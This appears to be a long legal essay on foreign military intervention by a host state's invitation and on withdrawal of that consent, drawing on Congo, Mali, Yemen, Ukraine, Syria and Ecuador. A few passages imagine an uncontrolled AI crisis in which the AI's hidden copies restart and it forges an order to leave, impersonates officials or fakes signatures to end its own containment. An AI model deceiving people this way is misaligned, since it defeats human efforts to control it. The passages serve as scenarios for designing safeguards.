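The leading authority on withdrawing consent is the International Court of Justice's 2005 judgment in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (*Congo v. Uganda*). Laurent Kabila took power in Congo in 1997 with armed support from Rwanda and Uganda, and he let Ugandan troops keep operating in the east. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol on security along their border. It did not expressly mention Ugandan troops, but the court held that it could reasonably be read as consent to their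 presence, and that the real source of that consent was an earlier, informal understanding.

The arrangement ended almost as casually. In late July 1998 Kabila announced that Rwandan forces would leave and that this marked the end of all foreign military presence. Ugandan troops stayed, and Uganda later argued that the announcement had concerned only Rwanda. The court rejected this and held that withdrawing consent required "no particular formalities". It found that Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August at the latest, when it openly accused Uganda of invading.

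Lieblich points out in *Intervention and Consent* that the withdrawal of consent can have severe consequences for the troops. The UN General Assembly's definition of aggression includes keeping forces in another country after the agreement that allowed them there has ended, so troops who were invited in can become aggressors by staying where they are.

The court's phrase "at the latest" leaves open whether consent had already ended with the July announcement. An intervening state that receives an ambiguous order to leave therefore takes a risk if it waits for a clearer one.

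Consent can thus begin and end informally, but the rules still favour the host, which can end the arrangement alone and require the intervening state to leave. This makes sense if foreign forces are normally expected to stay out, because their withdrawal only restores that situation.

### Why a disputed junta could end the arrangement

The same asymmetry helps explain why Mali's junta could end the French mission despite having taken power by force. French troops needed continuing consent to stay. Even if France had argued that the junta had no authority to withdraw consent, it would still have needed another Malian government that wanted the troops to remain, and there was none to rely on.

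France's conduct in 2013 would also have made the argument awkward. It had accepted an invitation from authorities that emerged after a coup, so it could not easily have claimed that coups deprive a government of any say over foreign troops. Traoré's government was arguably returning to constitutional rule, unlike the later junta. That difference might matter for a new invitation, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping an army in a country whose actual rulers have told it to leave.

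France's departure is only weak evidence of what it thought the law required. Relations between the two governments had broken down, so France may have wanted to leave anyway. A force that depends on local airfields, roads and soldiers can also do little once the authorities oppose it. UN troops left Mali too, although the Security Council can give a peacekeeping force a mandate that does not depend on the host's consent.

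### Can a host give up the right to withdraw?

Some agreements on foreign troops run for a fixed term or require notice of termination. A host that orders the troops out early may be breaking its promise. One argument for holding the host to the terms is that states often limit their sovereignty by treaty, and an intervening state may have spent heavily because it relied on the agreement.

Lieblich reports two answers to this argument. The lawyer Yoram Dinstein holds that a state can always withdraw its consent, even in breach of a treaty, as long as it still has a government capable of doing so. He argues that no treaty can override the ban on force, which he regards as a peremptory norm. David Wippman similarly reads an implied right of revocation into such agreements, because he thinks the state's will when the intervention happens should prevail over its will when it signed. Lieblich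 adds that if the right to withdraw overrides the treaty, it must also override any withdrawal procedure in the treaty.

If the host ignores an agreed notice period, the intervening state can therefore complain that the host broke the agreement, but it probably has no right to keep troops there against the host's will. The troops would presumably have a reasonable time to leave.

One possible exception is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, which allowed Turkey and Britain to intervene in Cyprus to protect the division of power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Wippman argues that the Cypriot government could not cancel this right unless both communities agreed. The argument is attractive because the guarantee would be worthless if the community in control of the government could cancel it alone. But it depends on a settlement between two communities that few states have.

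Lieblich mentions two broader possibilities but leaves both largely undeveloped. An undemocratic government that takes power in a revolution might be unable to cancel an invitation from the elected government it overthrew. A government that fails to protect its people from atrocities might also lose the right to object to intervention, under the doctrine of the responsibility to protect. The French left Mali despite the junta's disputed legitimacy and the danger from armed groups. Whether a later government can withdraw consent is a harder question when a treaty gave that consent in advance.

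The firmest exception is a force that the Security Council has authorised under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, because it does not legally need the host's consent. In 2010 Congo's government, by then under Joseph Kabila, asked all foreign forces to leave by mid-2011. The Council renamed the UN mission and allowed up to 2,000 troops to leave, but extended the mission's mandate. Lieblich notes, however, that the Council had earlier tied the mission's work to "close cooperation" with the government. A Council that wants a force to stay even if the government withdraws consent would need to avoid such wording.

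### If the capital changes hands during containment

Suppose a president invites foreign engineers to contain an AI that nobody controls. The engineers have disconnected half of the country's data centres and are searching the rest for hidden copies when army officers seize the capital and order the engineers out. If states treated the officers as they treated Mali's junta, the engineers would have to stop. The new rulers could then reconnect the data centres, and any copies the engineers had not found could start up again.

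Armed guards who stayed to protect the work after the host withdrew consent would risk becoming aggressors. Engineers who stayed would not be using force just by being there, but they would be carrying out a foreign state's operation without the host's permission. Remote access would pose the same problem, even if the passwords still worked.

Consent can be withdrawn without formalities, which would make matters worse. In Congo, a general announcement about foreign troops may have been enough to end Uganda's invitation. An order to leave during an AI crisis might likewise be a short broadcast or a message from an official's account, and an AI able to forge one could interrupt its own containment. The two governments could agree beforehand on a secure way to confirm any such order, which would help the engineers detect a forgery. But a genuine order sent another way would probably still end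 the consent.

The two states could instead use the agreement to limit the damage. It could require the foreign team to train local staff from the first day, share its list of infected machines and leave the disconnected sites in a condition that others could maintain. The host could promise to keep those sites offline after the team left. If it broke that promise, the other state could demand compliance but could not send the engineers back in on that ground alone.

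Foreign helpers would also have a reason to keep the government that invited them in office. After the attacks of April 2026, the Russian defence ministry claimed that its units in Mali had prevented a coup, according to TRT Afrika. A state whose engineers were halfway through containing an AI would face the same temptation to intervene, because a new government could send them home with the AI still running.

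## Yemen in 2015 and Ukraine in 2014: invitations from presidents who had fled

Unlike Traoré in Mali, President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi of Yemen and President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine had both lost their capitals when they asked neighbouring powers for military help. Hartwig (2019), in *Who Is the Host?*, notes that both presidents sought safety in a neighbouring state, faced opponents who denied their legitimacy, and no longer exercised effective power at home. Yet most governments supported or did not object to the intervention Hadi requested, while Russia was the only member of the UN Security Council to defend Yanukovych's request.

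### Hadi's letter to the Gulf monarchies

Hadi owed his office to an internationally supervised deal. In 2011, mass protests broke out against Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen's long-serving president. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six monarchies, then negotiated a transition in which Hadi, the vice-president, took over. Voters confirmed him in 2012 with 99.8% of the vote, but he was the only candidate, as Corten recounts in the book by Kritsiotis and colleagues.

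In September 2014 the Houthis, a rebel movement from the north-west, captured the capital, Sanaa. President Hadi resigned on 21 January 2015, and the rebels kept him under house arrest until he escaped to the southern port of Aden a month later. There he issued a statement effectively reversing his resignation and began meeting officials as president, according to *Crisis in Yemen*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR.

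Hadi had resigned and had not yet retracted his resignation when the Security Council adopted Resolution 2201 on 15 February. In it, the Council deplored the Houthis' dissolution of parliament and demanded an end to hostilities against "the legitimate authorities of Yemen", which Corten nevertheless takes to mean Hadi and his government. On 22 March the Council issued a statement that named Hadi and supported his legitimacy.

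Two days later Hadi wrote to the rulers of the six Gulf monarchies, asking for "immediate support in every form", including military intervention, to stop a Houthi advance on Aden and to help Yemen fight al-Qaeda and Islamic State. He then left for Riyadh, and a Saudi-led coalition launched its operation on 26 March. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait justified the operation in a joint statement that quoted his letter in full. Oman, the sixth monarchy, did not join the statement. The UN circulated the statement as document S/2015/217, the UN Security Council's *Identical letters dated 26 March 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Qatar* (2015).

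In Resolution 2216, adopted on 14 April, the UN Security Council noted that Hadi had requested military intervention, reaffirmed its support for his legitimacy and demanded that the Houthis leave Sanaa. It did not authorise the coalition to use force. In *The Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form*, Hakimi argues that Council decisions which condone an operation without formally authorising it are also part of the law, and Resolution 2216 fits her description well.

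Fourteen members voted for the resolution and Russia abstained. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *7426th meeting* (2015), Britain supported the intervention as "taking place at the request of President Hadi". The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that the sponsors had refused to demand a ceasefire from all sides and a comprehensive arms embargo, but he did not dispute Hadi's right to ask for troops. Outside the Council, Deeks (2015) remarked in *International Legal Justification for the Yemen Intervention*, four days into the bombing, that hardly anyone was discussing its legal basis.

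One group, the advocacy organisation Gulf Institute, did object. Its *Investigation* (2015) argued that Hadi's request was worthless because his term had expired in February 2014 under the transition plan that the Security Council itself had endorsed. The Council had in effect answered this argument in Resolution 2140 of that same month, which found that the transition "has not yet been fully achieved" and called on Yemenis to respect it. The weakness of this answer is that it lets a transitional president stay in office for as long as the transition keeps failing.

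### Yanukovych's letter to Putin

Yanukovych had faced protests since November 2013. On 21 February 2014 he signed an agreement with the opposition that the foreign ministers of Germany, France and Poland had helped negotiate. He left Kyiv the next day, and parliament voted to remove him. On 23 February it gave its speaker the president's duties, according to *S/2014/132* from Security Council Report, an organisation that monitors the UN Security Council.

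Parliament voted to declare that Yanukovych had withdrawn from his duties in a "non-constitutional manner" and called an election for 25 May. Fox (2014), in *Ukraine Insta-Symposium*, could not tell whether parliament had removed the president or merely recorded that he was gone. Yanukovych's supporters argued that parliament had followed neither the impeachment procedure nor the resignation procedure.

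On 3 March, as Russian troops surrounded Ukrainian bases in Crimea, Churkin read the UN Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych called on President Vladimir Putin to use Russia's armed forces to restore "legitimacy, peace, law and order and stability" (*7125th meeting*, 2014). Churkin dated the letter to 1 March and offered to show members a photocopy. According to *The Yanukovych Letter* (Grant, 2015), Russia also sent the Council a similar statement by Yanukovych dated 3 March.

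The dates are a problem for Russia. Ukraine's ambassador told the Council that about 16,000 Russian troops had arrived in Crimea since 24 February, five days before the letter was dated. Churkin replied that an agreement on Russia's naval base allowed up to 25,000 troops there, whereas Ukraine put the limit at 11,000. If the Ukrainian account is right, the letter could not have made the first arrivals lawful, because approval given afterwards only waives a complaint.

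Russia also relied on a request from the prime minister of Crimea, who had taken office a few days earlier. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, answered that the ban on force would mean nothing if regional authorities could invite a neighbour's army on their own. Fox agrees with her.

The letter from Yanukovych was received no better. Britain's ambassador described him as a leader who had "abandoned his office, his capital and his country", and Power denied that Russia's action was a "consensual intervention". China avoided taking sides. Russia relied on Yanukovych's authority as the legitimate president, but Churkin then weakened that argument by telling the Council that Yanukovych would never return to power.

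### Constitutional procedure

If governments had decided on constitutional procedure, Ukraine's Yanukovych would have had a better claim than Yemen's Hadi. Yanukovych never resigned, and it is at least doubtful that parliament removed him properly. Hadi did resign, and Hartwig questions whether he could take the presidency back on his own. Russia's ambassador, Churkin, argued against Yanukovych's removal by asking the UN Security Council to imagine Congress voting to impeach Barack Obama while he was in California, and Mitt Romney arriving at the White House.

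Fox observes that states seldom base recognition on disputed readings of another country's constitution, though the 2009 coup in Honduras may be an exception. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge such disputes, and both sides can usually find a clause that supports them. In Yemen and Ukraine, governments used arguments about procedure mainly to defend positions they had taken for other reasons.

A separate constitutional objection to Yanukovych's invitation does carry weight. Power told the Council that under Ukraine's constitution only parliament could approve the presence of foreign troops. If so, Yanukovych could not have invited them on his own authority even if he had still been governing from Kyiv. Grant connects this with Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state's consent to a treaty may be invalid if it manifestly violated an internal rule of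 fundamental importance. Nobody seems to have held Hadi to this standard. He cited his constitutional responsibility to protect the people, and the five Gulf states accepted that.

### A working successor government

Ukraine had a parliament elected before the crisis, an acting president and a cabinet. On 2 March that parliament urged Russia to return its forces to their bases. Russia was therefore relying on an absent president's consent despite a clear objection from the people running the country. Fox concludes that effective control was the most reliable test of who could invite troops into Ukraine on 1 March, and that Yanukovych did not meet it. Kyiv's loss of Crimea did not strengthen his claim, because there was no sign that he controlled it either.

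Yemen had no comparable successor government. The Houthis held the capital and had dissolved parliament, and the Security Council was demanding that they leave. If other states had rejected Hadi's request, Yemen would have had nobody they accepted as able to ask for help, whereas Ukraine still had a government after they rejected Yanukovych's request.

Effective control therefore explains the Ukrainian case but makes the Yemeni one harder to justify. If holding the capital and much of the territory were enough, the Houthis would have had a stronger claim than Hadi. *The Saudi-led Military Intervention in Yemen's Civil War*, a legal case study, reports that the rebels controlled most of the territory before the coalition shifted the balance against them. Corten thinks it an exaggeration to say that Hadi had lost all control when he wrote his letter, but still doubts that the invitation was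 valid. He notes that in the 1990s the Security Council authorised operations in Somalia, Haiti and Albania even though leaders there had consented, which suggests that a powerless government's consent was not enough.

### Recognition and the Security Council

Outside governments had taken a position on both presidents before either letter was written. The Council affirmed Hadi's legitimacy two days before he asked for troops. The day before Yanukovych dated his letter, a US spokesperson said he had lost legitimacy because he had "abdicated his responsibilities", according to Opinio Juris' *Who Speaks for Ukraine?* (2014). The order matters because an intervening state will nearly always recognise whoever invited it. Recognition is better evidence when it comes before the invitation and from states that are not sending troops.

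For Hartwig, the difference between the cases is that the Security Council treated Hadi as the legitimate president and referred to his request without criticism, but did neither for Yanukovych. When the bombing of Yemen began, the UN Secretary-General's spokesman also recalled the Council's statement in support of Hadi, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

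The Council's silence on Yanukovych is weaker evidence than its support for Hadi. Russia could have vetoed any resolution that recognised the new government in Kyiv, so the absence of one is little evidence of what the members thought. Their speeches are more useful, and in them only Russia defended Yanukovych.

The Council had backed ousted presidents before. Fox cites Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti, whom a multinational force was sent to restore in 1994, and Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone, whom West African troops restored in 1998. He stresses that the UN had monitored their elections and that the Council had recognised them and authorised force. The Council also recognised Hadi, but his election offered voters no choice, and the Council did not authorise the coalition's campaign. Acceptance of his invitation therefore went further than these precedents.

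Corten attributes the Council's support for Hadi to his government's origins in a transition that the UN had supervised, and to the fear that al-Qaeda would profit from a collapse. The members had sponsored the arrangement that put Hadi in office, so they had a stake in denying that an armed group could end it. Yanukovych had no such connection with the Council. France had helped to negotiate his agreement of 21 February, and it blamed the agreement's failure partly on his flight.

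### What the intervening states wanted

The coalition's stated aim was close to the Council's, since both wanted the Houthis out of Sanaa and the transition resumed. Russia's stated aims shifted between protecting Russian speakers and restoring order. Returning the president to office would have matched the letter best, but Churkin had ruled that out. Later in March Russia annexed Crimea. A request to defend the people of Ukraine cannot be read to cover taking part of their territory, so the annexation would have exceeded the consent even if Yanukovych had been entitled to give it.

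But the annexation came after other governments had rejected the letter, so it cannot explain the rejection. The coalition's aims were also open to criticism. Luca Ferro and Tom Ruys, whom Corten quotes, argue that the coalition sought to defeat the Houthis outright and return Hadi to power, when a lawful response to foreign meddling would only have cancelled its effects. The purpose-based approach forbids an invited army to decide who governs, so if applied strictly it would have condemned the intervention in Yemen as well as the one in Ukraine.

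### Explanations that came later

In March 2015 the Gulf states called the Houthis a tool of outside forces but did not name Iran. Iran denied giving the Houthis active military support, and Corten finds that nobody had yet produced proof of it. Yemeni, American and British officials openly accused Iran in later years, and the accusation became one of the main justifications for the war. The Security Council never adopted it, and Resolution 2216 referred to Hadi's letter without mentioning his appeal to self-defence. Iran's role may matter a great deal to whether the intervention was lawful, but the Council did not support Hadi on that ground.

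The United States was also late to explain how the two presidents differed. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US Denies Parallels Between Ousters of Presidents in Yemen, Ukraine* (2015) that State Department spokeswoman Marie Harf said in April 2015 that an armed rebel group had not been taking over major parts of Kyiv when Yanukovych left. The contrast is fair, although Russia claimed that armed radicals had driven Yanukovych out. But in 2014 Washington had complained that Yanukovych left his post, and Hadi had also left his by the time Harf spoke.

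The best explanation for why states rejected Yanukovych's letter is that Ukraine had a working government that opposed the intervention. In Hadi's case, the Security Council's earlier support was decisive, and the lack of any acceptable alternative helped. Hartwig dislikes this result and would deny every legitimate but powerless government the right to invite troops, leaving the decision to the Council. Supporters of negative equality, the view that outsiders may not give military help to either side in a civil war, would also reject Hadi's invitation. These are arguments about what the rule should be, and they do not fit what states did in 2015.

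A government that has fallen may also keep a little of its authority for a short time. Peters reports in *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent* that after the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, Germany sent forces to evacuate its citizens and relied on the "continuous consent" of the overthrown Afghan government. An evacuation is brief and does not determine who rules, so this example gives little support for a long campaign on behalf of an exiled government.

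### From one exiled president to a divided council

Hadi remained abroad for years. According to Alshuwaiter's *President Hadi and the future of legitimacy in Yemen* (2020), he rarely appeared in public by 2020, and some people speculated that he was under house arrest in Saudi Arabia. The rumour posed a legal difficulty even if it was false, because the state that relied most on Hadi's consent was also sheltering him, and outsiders had few ways to check whether he was still free to withdraw that consent.

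In April 2022, an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council headed by Rashad al-Alimi took over President Hadi's powers. Its factions all opposed the Houthis but had different foreign backers. Saudi Arabia backed al-Alimi, while the UAE backed the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist movement. The movement's leader, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, became a deputy head of the leadership council, even though it claimed to govern a united Yemen.

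The arrangement broke down in December 2025. The separatists launched an offensive in the eastern governorates of Hadramawt and Mahra, and by 10 December members of the leadership council openly disagreed about whether the separatists should withdraw, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, December 10, 2025* (2025). On 30 December the Saudi-led coalition bombed the southern port of Mukalla, saying it was targeting foreign military support for the separatists. Shortly afterwards al-Alimi told all Emirati forces to leave Yemen within 24 hours, Ehab and Abdallah (2025) reported for Reuters.

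His decree also cancelled the joint defence agreement with the UAE and ordered a force loyal to him to take over every military camp in the two governorates, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2025). He declared a 90-day state of emergency and a 72-hour blockade of ports and crossings.

Four of the eight members, including al-Zubaidi, rejected the decree the same day, as the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, noted. They said al-Alimi's orders lacked consensus and the UAE remained a main partner against the Houthis, according to a Reuters story carried by Aaj English TV. Shafaq News' *Yemen cancels defense pact with UAE* (2025) adds that they called the decision a "clear breach" of the framework that gave the council its powers.

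The UAE announced within hours that it was withdrawing its remaining forces. Al-Batati and El-Tabei (2025) reported that the UAE described them as counter-terrorism teams and said it was withdrawing them "of its own volition". By saying this, the UAE could comply without conceding that al-Alimi had the authority to expel it. The UAE was one of the five states that signed the 2015 joint statement quoting Hadi's letter.

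### Who could tell the Emiratis to leave?

Recognition had determined who could speak for Yemen in 2015, but it could not resolve this dispute because both sides belonged to the recognised authority. Al-Alimi's order was enough to end Yemen's consent if he could speak for the state alone, since a host state can withdraw consent without formalities. But if he needed his colleagues' agreement, half of them had publicly refused it.

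Article 46 concerns consent to treaties, but it could serve as a guide here by analogy. A breach of the council's internal rules would then invalidate its decision only if the breach was manifest and the rule was fundamental. The objectors' prompt protest alerted the UAE to a possible breach, but it did not prove that the rules required consensus for a decision of this kind, and a foreign government cannot be expected to judge every dispute within its host's cabinet.

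Another approach is to ask what should happen when the doubt cannot be resolved. The reasoning in the Congo and Mali cases suggests that foreign forces need continuing consent, and it is hard to say that a state still consents when half of its recognised leadership wants them gone. On this view, an evenly split council could make the troops' presence unlawful even though it could not invite them. The drawback is that one faction could expel a force on which the rest of the government depends. One could argue instead that an agreement to admit foreign troops lasts until the competent body cancels it, so a tied council leaves them in place.

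In 2015 Hadi asked for help against the Houthis and terrorist groups. That request did not cover the coalition's later bombing of supplies for the separatists in Mukalla, so the coalition needed newer consent. This consent would have had to come from a leadership in which the separatists' own leader held a seat.

### If an AI crisis cuts leaders off from the capital

If an AI makes a capital's communications and power supply unusable and the president moves to a provincial base or across the border, Hadi's case suggests that the president could still invite foreign help. One reason Corten gives for requiring effective control is that a government that has lost its territory to a rebellion can hardly claim to represent the will of the whole population. But when a foreign invasion causes the loss, as in Kuwait in 1990, the government in exile can still ask for help, because its defeat shows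 nothing about what its people want. A technical failure also shows nothing about what they want, so a government that an AI has driven out should keep its authority too.

The argument weakens if people at home have organised a replacement. Power's complaint about Yanukovych was that he had left the presidency vacant for two days in a crisis. A network failure could easily keep a blameless president out of contact for that long. If parliament then appointed an acting president and refused foreign help, the Ukrainian precedent would favour the acting president, even though the absent one had not abandoned the office. An intervening state invited by the absent president should at least consult the people running the ministries. If both presidents agree to admit a team of engineers, the state can send them before deciding which one holds the office.

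The Yanukovych letter also shows how hard it can be to prove that a request is authentic. Other governments first learned of the letter from Russia, the state relying on it, whose ambassador had a photocopy. Peters notes that Yanukovych confirmed the request in a press interview about a month later. That may help show that he had made it, but governments had to respond long before then. When an AI can fabricate a signature or a video call, a displaced leader would do better to make the request to several governments at once, through embassies or in person, so that the intervening state is not the only witness.

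Other states could clarify the leader's position by saying early whom they recognise as speaking for the country. The Security Council did this for Hadi two days before he asked for troops, which made it difficult to argue later that the coalition had recognised him only because it suited them. In an AI crisis, a veto could block such a statement, but a regional organisation or a large group of governments could issue one instead, though with less authority.

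A country might also prepare for the loss of its president by giving emergency powers to a group of deputies in different places. Yemen's leadership council shows the danger of doing so without clear rules on foreign help. The rules would need to specify how many deputies can admit a foreign team and how many can expel it. If one deputy can expel the team, an AI could stop its work by deceiving or impersonating just one person. Requiring a majority would protect better against deception, but the deputies may be unable to reach one another.

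## Syria from 2015: an invitation from a government accused of atrocities

Bashar al-Assad was still in his capital when he asked Russia for military help in 2015, unlike the absent presidents of Yemen and Ukraine. The problem with his invitation was that his forces had attacked peaceful protesters in 2011 and committed war crimes, including chemical attacks, in the civil war that followed. His case raises two issues that an AI crisis could also raise: whether a government can forfeit the right to invite foreign help by abusing its own people, and whether there are things that no government can authorise foreigners to do.

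### A government and a "legitimate representative"

By September 2015 Assad's government had lost much of Syria to rebels and to Islamic State (ISIL), a jihadist group that also held territory in Iraq. The government still held Damascus and Syria's seat at the United Nations.

Many states had meanwhile recognised an opposition alliance, the Syrian National Coalition, as the "legitimate representative" of the Syrian people. They did not recognise it as a new government, and they went on dealing with Assad's diplomats as the representatives of Syria. Peters notes that during the Arab Spring, outside states mostly chose labels of this kind and avoided calling an opposition movement a government. She suggests they may have wanted to raise the opposition's standing and to reduce the risk that arming it would count as unlawful intervention.

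According to Peters, the states that armed the opposition never claimed a right to intervene on its side. They concealed their arms deliveries or described them as "non-lethal" or humanitarian aid. They would have had a convenient legal argument if the label had given the opposition the power to invite foreign help, so their conduct suggests that they did not think the label had much legal effect.

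The way states handle recognition helps explain why Assad kept his status. Kenny and Butler (2019), in *The Legality of 'Intervention by Invitation' in Situations of R2P Violations*, quote an older observation by the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck that states rarely withdraw recognition from an established regime that has lost control unless a single new regime has taken its place. She also thought that representing a state at the UN confers a legitimacy that recognition by individual states does not. Syria's opposition consisted of many rival groups, none of which could have taken over the state in 2015.

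### Russia's justification and the objections to it

Russia began its air strikes on 30 September 2015. In a letter to the UN Security Council dated 15 October, it cited a request from Assad for "military assistance in combating" ISIL and "other terrorist groups operating in Syria". Syria confirmed the request in its own letter, dated 14 October. Evidence of the invitation therefore came directly from the inviting government, whereas the evidence for the Yanukovych letter was a photocopy held by Russia.

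Other governments objected mainly to Russia's choice of targets. *Consent is Not Enough* (Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Russia at first claimed to be attacking only ISIL and later said it would attack "all terrorists". The United States, the European Union and Syrian rebels alleged that it was really bombing Assad's other opponents. By mid-2016 the strikes had reportedly killed more than 2,000 civilians. On 3 October 2015 a group of Western and Arab states called on Russia to stop attacking the opposition and civilians and "to focus its efforts on fighting ISIL", a demand that makes sense only if Russia was entitled to fight ISIL in Syria.

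The United States, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states denied that Assad's government was legitimate. But Peters finds that they did not question its legal capacity to invite foreign forces or Russia's right to respond. She adds that they also never affirmed a right to help a government that commits mass atrocities. Their silence leaves some doubt, but they did not call Assad's invitation invalid even though they had strong political reasons to do so.

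Russia could also have argued that it was responding to foreign support for the rebels, a justification that even supporters of negative equality accept. Instead, it treated the whole armed opposition as terrorists. Corten reads such justifications as a sign that states accept a limit on helping a government win a civil war, while Fox doubts that a handful of cases can establish such a limit. Marxsen, in *Half-Hearted Multilateralisation of a Unilateral Doctrine*, observes that the disagreement has little practical effect, because "terrorism" and similar terms are vague enough to give almost any intervening state a respectable justification.

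### The coalition that did not want Assad's consent

A US-led coalition had been bombing ISIL in Syria since September 2014. Iraq had asked for help against the group, so the coalition's strikes in Iraq were fairly easy to justify, but Iraq could not authorise strikes in Syria. The United States therefore claimed to be defending Iraq against attacks from Syrian territory, and argued that it could act there because Syria was "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many states and lawyers reject this argument because Syria was not responsible for ISIL's attacks and was itself fighting the group.

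Assad's government had offered a simpler basis. In August 2014 it announced that everyone, including Britain and the United States, was welcome to strike ISIL in Syria if they first coordinated fully with Damascus. The Western states did not want to be seen working with Assad. They never gave a legal reason for refusing, and Peters reports that some observers attributed the refusal to political expediency. Their refusal is therefore poor evidence that they thought his consent would have been invalid.

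Assad may even have consented to the strikes without being asked. Deeks writes in *Consent as Concealment* that Syria's foreign minister first warned that his government would treat any uncoordinated strike as aggression. Later Syrian statements were friendlier, and one suggested that the strikes were going "in the right direction". Some commentators took this as tacit consent, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that consent be clear. Assad's government had explicitly required coordination, and its satisfaction with the results did not amount to dropping that condition.

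Deeks's broader concern is that doubtful consent lets an intervening state avoid saying whether it has another legal basis and what facts support it. A state that claims self-defence, by contrast, has to report to the Security Council, and its letter usually contains some of those facts.

In Resolution 2249 of November 2015, the Security Council called on capable states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" against ISIL in the territory the group held. The Council encouraged this action without authorising it and did not choose between the two legal theories, so Russia could go on relying on Assad's request and the coalition on self-defence.

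### Invitations to take part in atrocities

Several lawyers have developed arguments that suggest Assad's crimes invalidated his invitation, though governments did not argue this. Peters treats an invitation as a unilateral act by the host state. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and the International Law Commission applies the same rule to unilateral acts. The bans on genocide and crimes against humanity are peremptory norms. An invitation to help commit such crimes is therefore void, since a state cannot pass on authority it does not have.

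An intervention can still be lawful when the invitation is void. By analogy with the law of treaties, Peters would protect an intervening state that relied on the invitation in good faith. A state that knew about the inviting government's crimes would not be protected, and Russia would find it hard to claim that in 2015 it knew nothing of Assad's crimes.

Governments do not ask for help with atrocities, and Assad asked for help against terrorists. Anyone who calls his request void must therefore look past its wording to what he and Russia expected to do together. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Responsibility to Protect as a Responsibility to Deny* uses Russia's intervention to illustrate how easily an intervening state can deny taking part in its host's crimes. It therefore argues that a government committing such crimes should have no right to invite any state to intervene.

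Kenny and Butler propose a procedure for doing this, based on the responsibility to protect. They argue that a government that commits genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity, or is complicit in them, should lose the right to invite forces that would help it repress its people. The loss would take effect only once the UN General Assembly had declared that the crimes were taking place. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so Russia alone could not have blocked a declaration about Syria. The drawback is that a political majority would decide which governments may ask for help.

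All this goes further than current state practice. Peters concedes that states' behaviour in the Syrian war did not reflect the principles she sets out.

### Force that the host could not use itself

Hathaway and colleagues make a different argument, which can apply even to a government that has committed no atrocities. In January 2016, armed activists occupied the headquarters of a wildlife refuge in Oregon. President Obama could have sent the police but could not lawfully have ordered a drone strike. Hathaway and colleagues imagine that he had instead invited Canada to bomb the activists. If the host's consent were all that mattered, Canada could lawfully have carried out an attack that the American government was forbidden to make.

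To close this loophole, they rely on the threshold for an armed conflict inside a state. Under a test from a 1995 decision of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, the state must be fighting an organised armed group, and the violence must reach a certain intensity. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy fighters once this threshold is met. Otherwise, human rights law generally allows the authorities to kill only as a last resort, against an imminent threat to life. A host state can consent only to what it could lawfully do itself. The intervening state must make its own assessment and may not rely on consent that manifestly violates human rights law.

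Russia's campaign is one of their opening examples, but the threshold would have done little to restrain it, because Syria in 2015 was plainly in an armed conflict. The law of armed conflict already forbade deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever Assad had agreed to. Bahrain in 2011, another of their examples, suits the argument better. About 1,500 Saudi and Emirati troops entered at the government's invitation while it was suppressing street protests. Police rules applied there, and the invitation could not replace them with the rules of war.

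Syria also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a government can cross the threshold by its own violence. One speaker at a 2017 panel of the American Society of International Law called this reasoning circular, since it comes close to allowing force on the ground that force is already being used. He proposed that a government may begin hostilities at home only in response to an armed attack, and may invite others to join only if it meets that condition. On this view, Assad's attacks on protesters in 2011 would matter a great deal to his invitation four years later, although it would be hard to say whether they still counted against a request for help in fighting ISIL.

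### US operations in Ecuador in 2026

Crootof has since applied the argument to American operations in Latin America, in Just Security's *A Dangerous Legal Loophole*. Responsible Statecraft's *US joint military operations in the Americas?* reports that US and Ecuadorian forces began joint operations against organised crime on 3 March 2026, including a combined strike on the armed group Comandos de la Frontera. The United States also announced that it had taken part in a strike on a drug camp, but the site turned out to be a dairy farm.

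Crootof concludes that if American strikes in the region rest on consent alone, they are "probably unlawful". The targets appear to be criminals. Ecuador could not lawfully kill them unless they posed an imminent threat, so it could not invite the United States to kill them either. She finds little factual support for the United States' claim that it is in an armed conflict with some of the groups it is fighting in the region.

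Drug gangs have killed thousands of people in Ecuador, and she accepts that the violence there might meet the threshold. She mainly objects that nobody in the US administration seems to have checked whether it does. Even if Ecuador did qualify, the finding would not apply to Guatemala or Honduras.

The operations continued in August, when Ecuadorian forces destroyed a clandestine site in Esmeraldas province with American support. Responsible Statecraft reported that late that month the commander of US forces in the region and the defence ministers of Ecuador and Colombia agreed to move from occasional missions to sustained combined operations along the two countries' border.

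### Does a limit on force affect the invitation?

One reply to these arguments is that they concern how an invited state may use force and do not affect the right to invite it. In *Military Intervention by Consent and Its Relationship to International Human Rights Law*, Horowitz says that consent may well settle whether the intervening state has broken the ban on force, but human rights law still restricts the kind of force the host can permit. In his example, a state could allow the United States to hold prisoners on its soil after the attacks of September 2001, but it could not allow torture.

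Robert Taylor of Harvard Law School, who spoke after Horowitz on the same panel, gave consent a wider effect. He argued that the ban on force protects states, so once the host state has agreed, no one else's rights are affected. American troops in Iraq harmed ISIL but did not violate its rights. This reasoning works for the UN Charter's ban on force, but it does not answer the human rights argument, because a farmer mistakenly bombed by a foreign air force has rights that his government cannot waive.

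The two positions differ on which of an invited state's acts are unlawful. If Assad's invitation was void and Russia knew why, its whole campaign was an unlawful use of force against Syria. If the invitation was valid, Russia was entitled to be there but was responsible for each unlawful attack, and possibly for complicity in Assad's crimes. The second position fits governments' reactions in 2015 much better, since they told Russia what to stop bombing but did not tell it to leave.

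### After Assad

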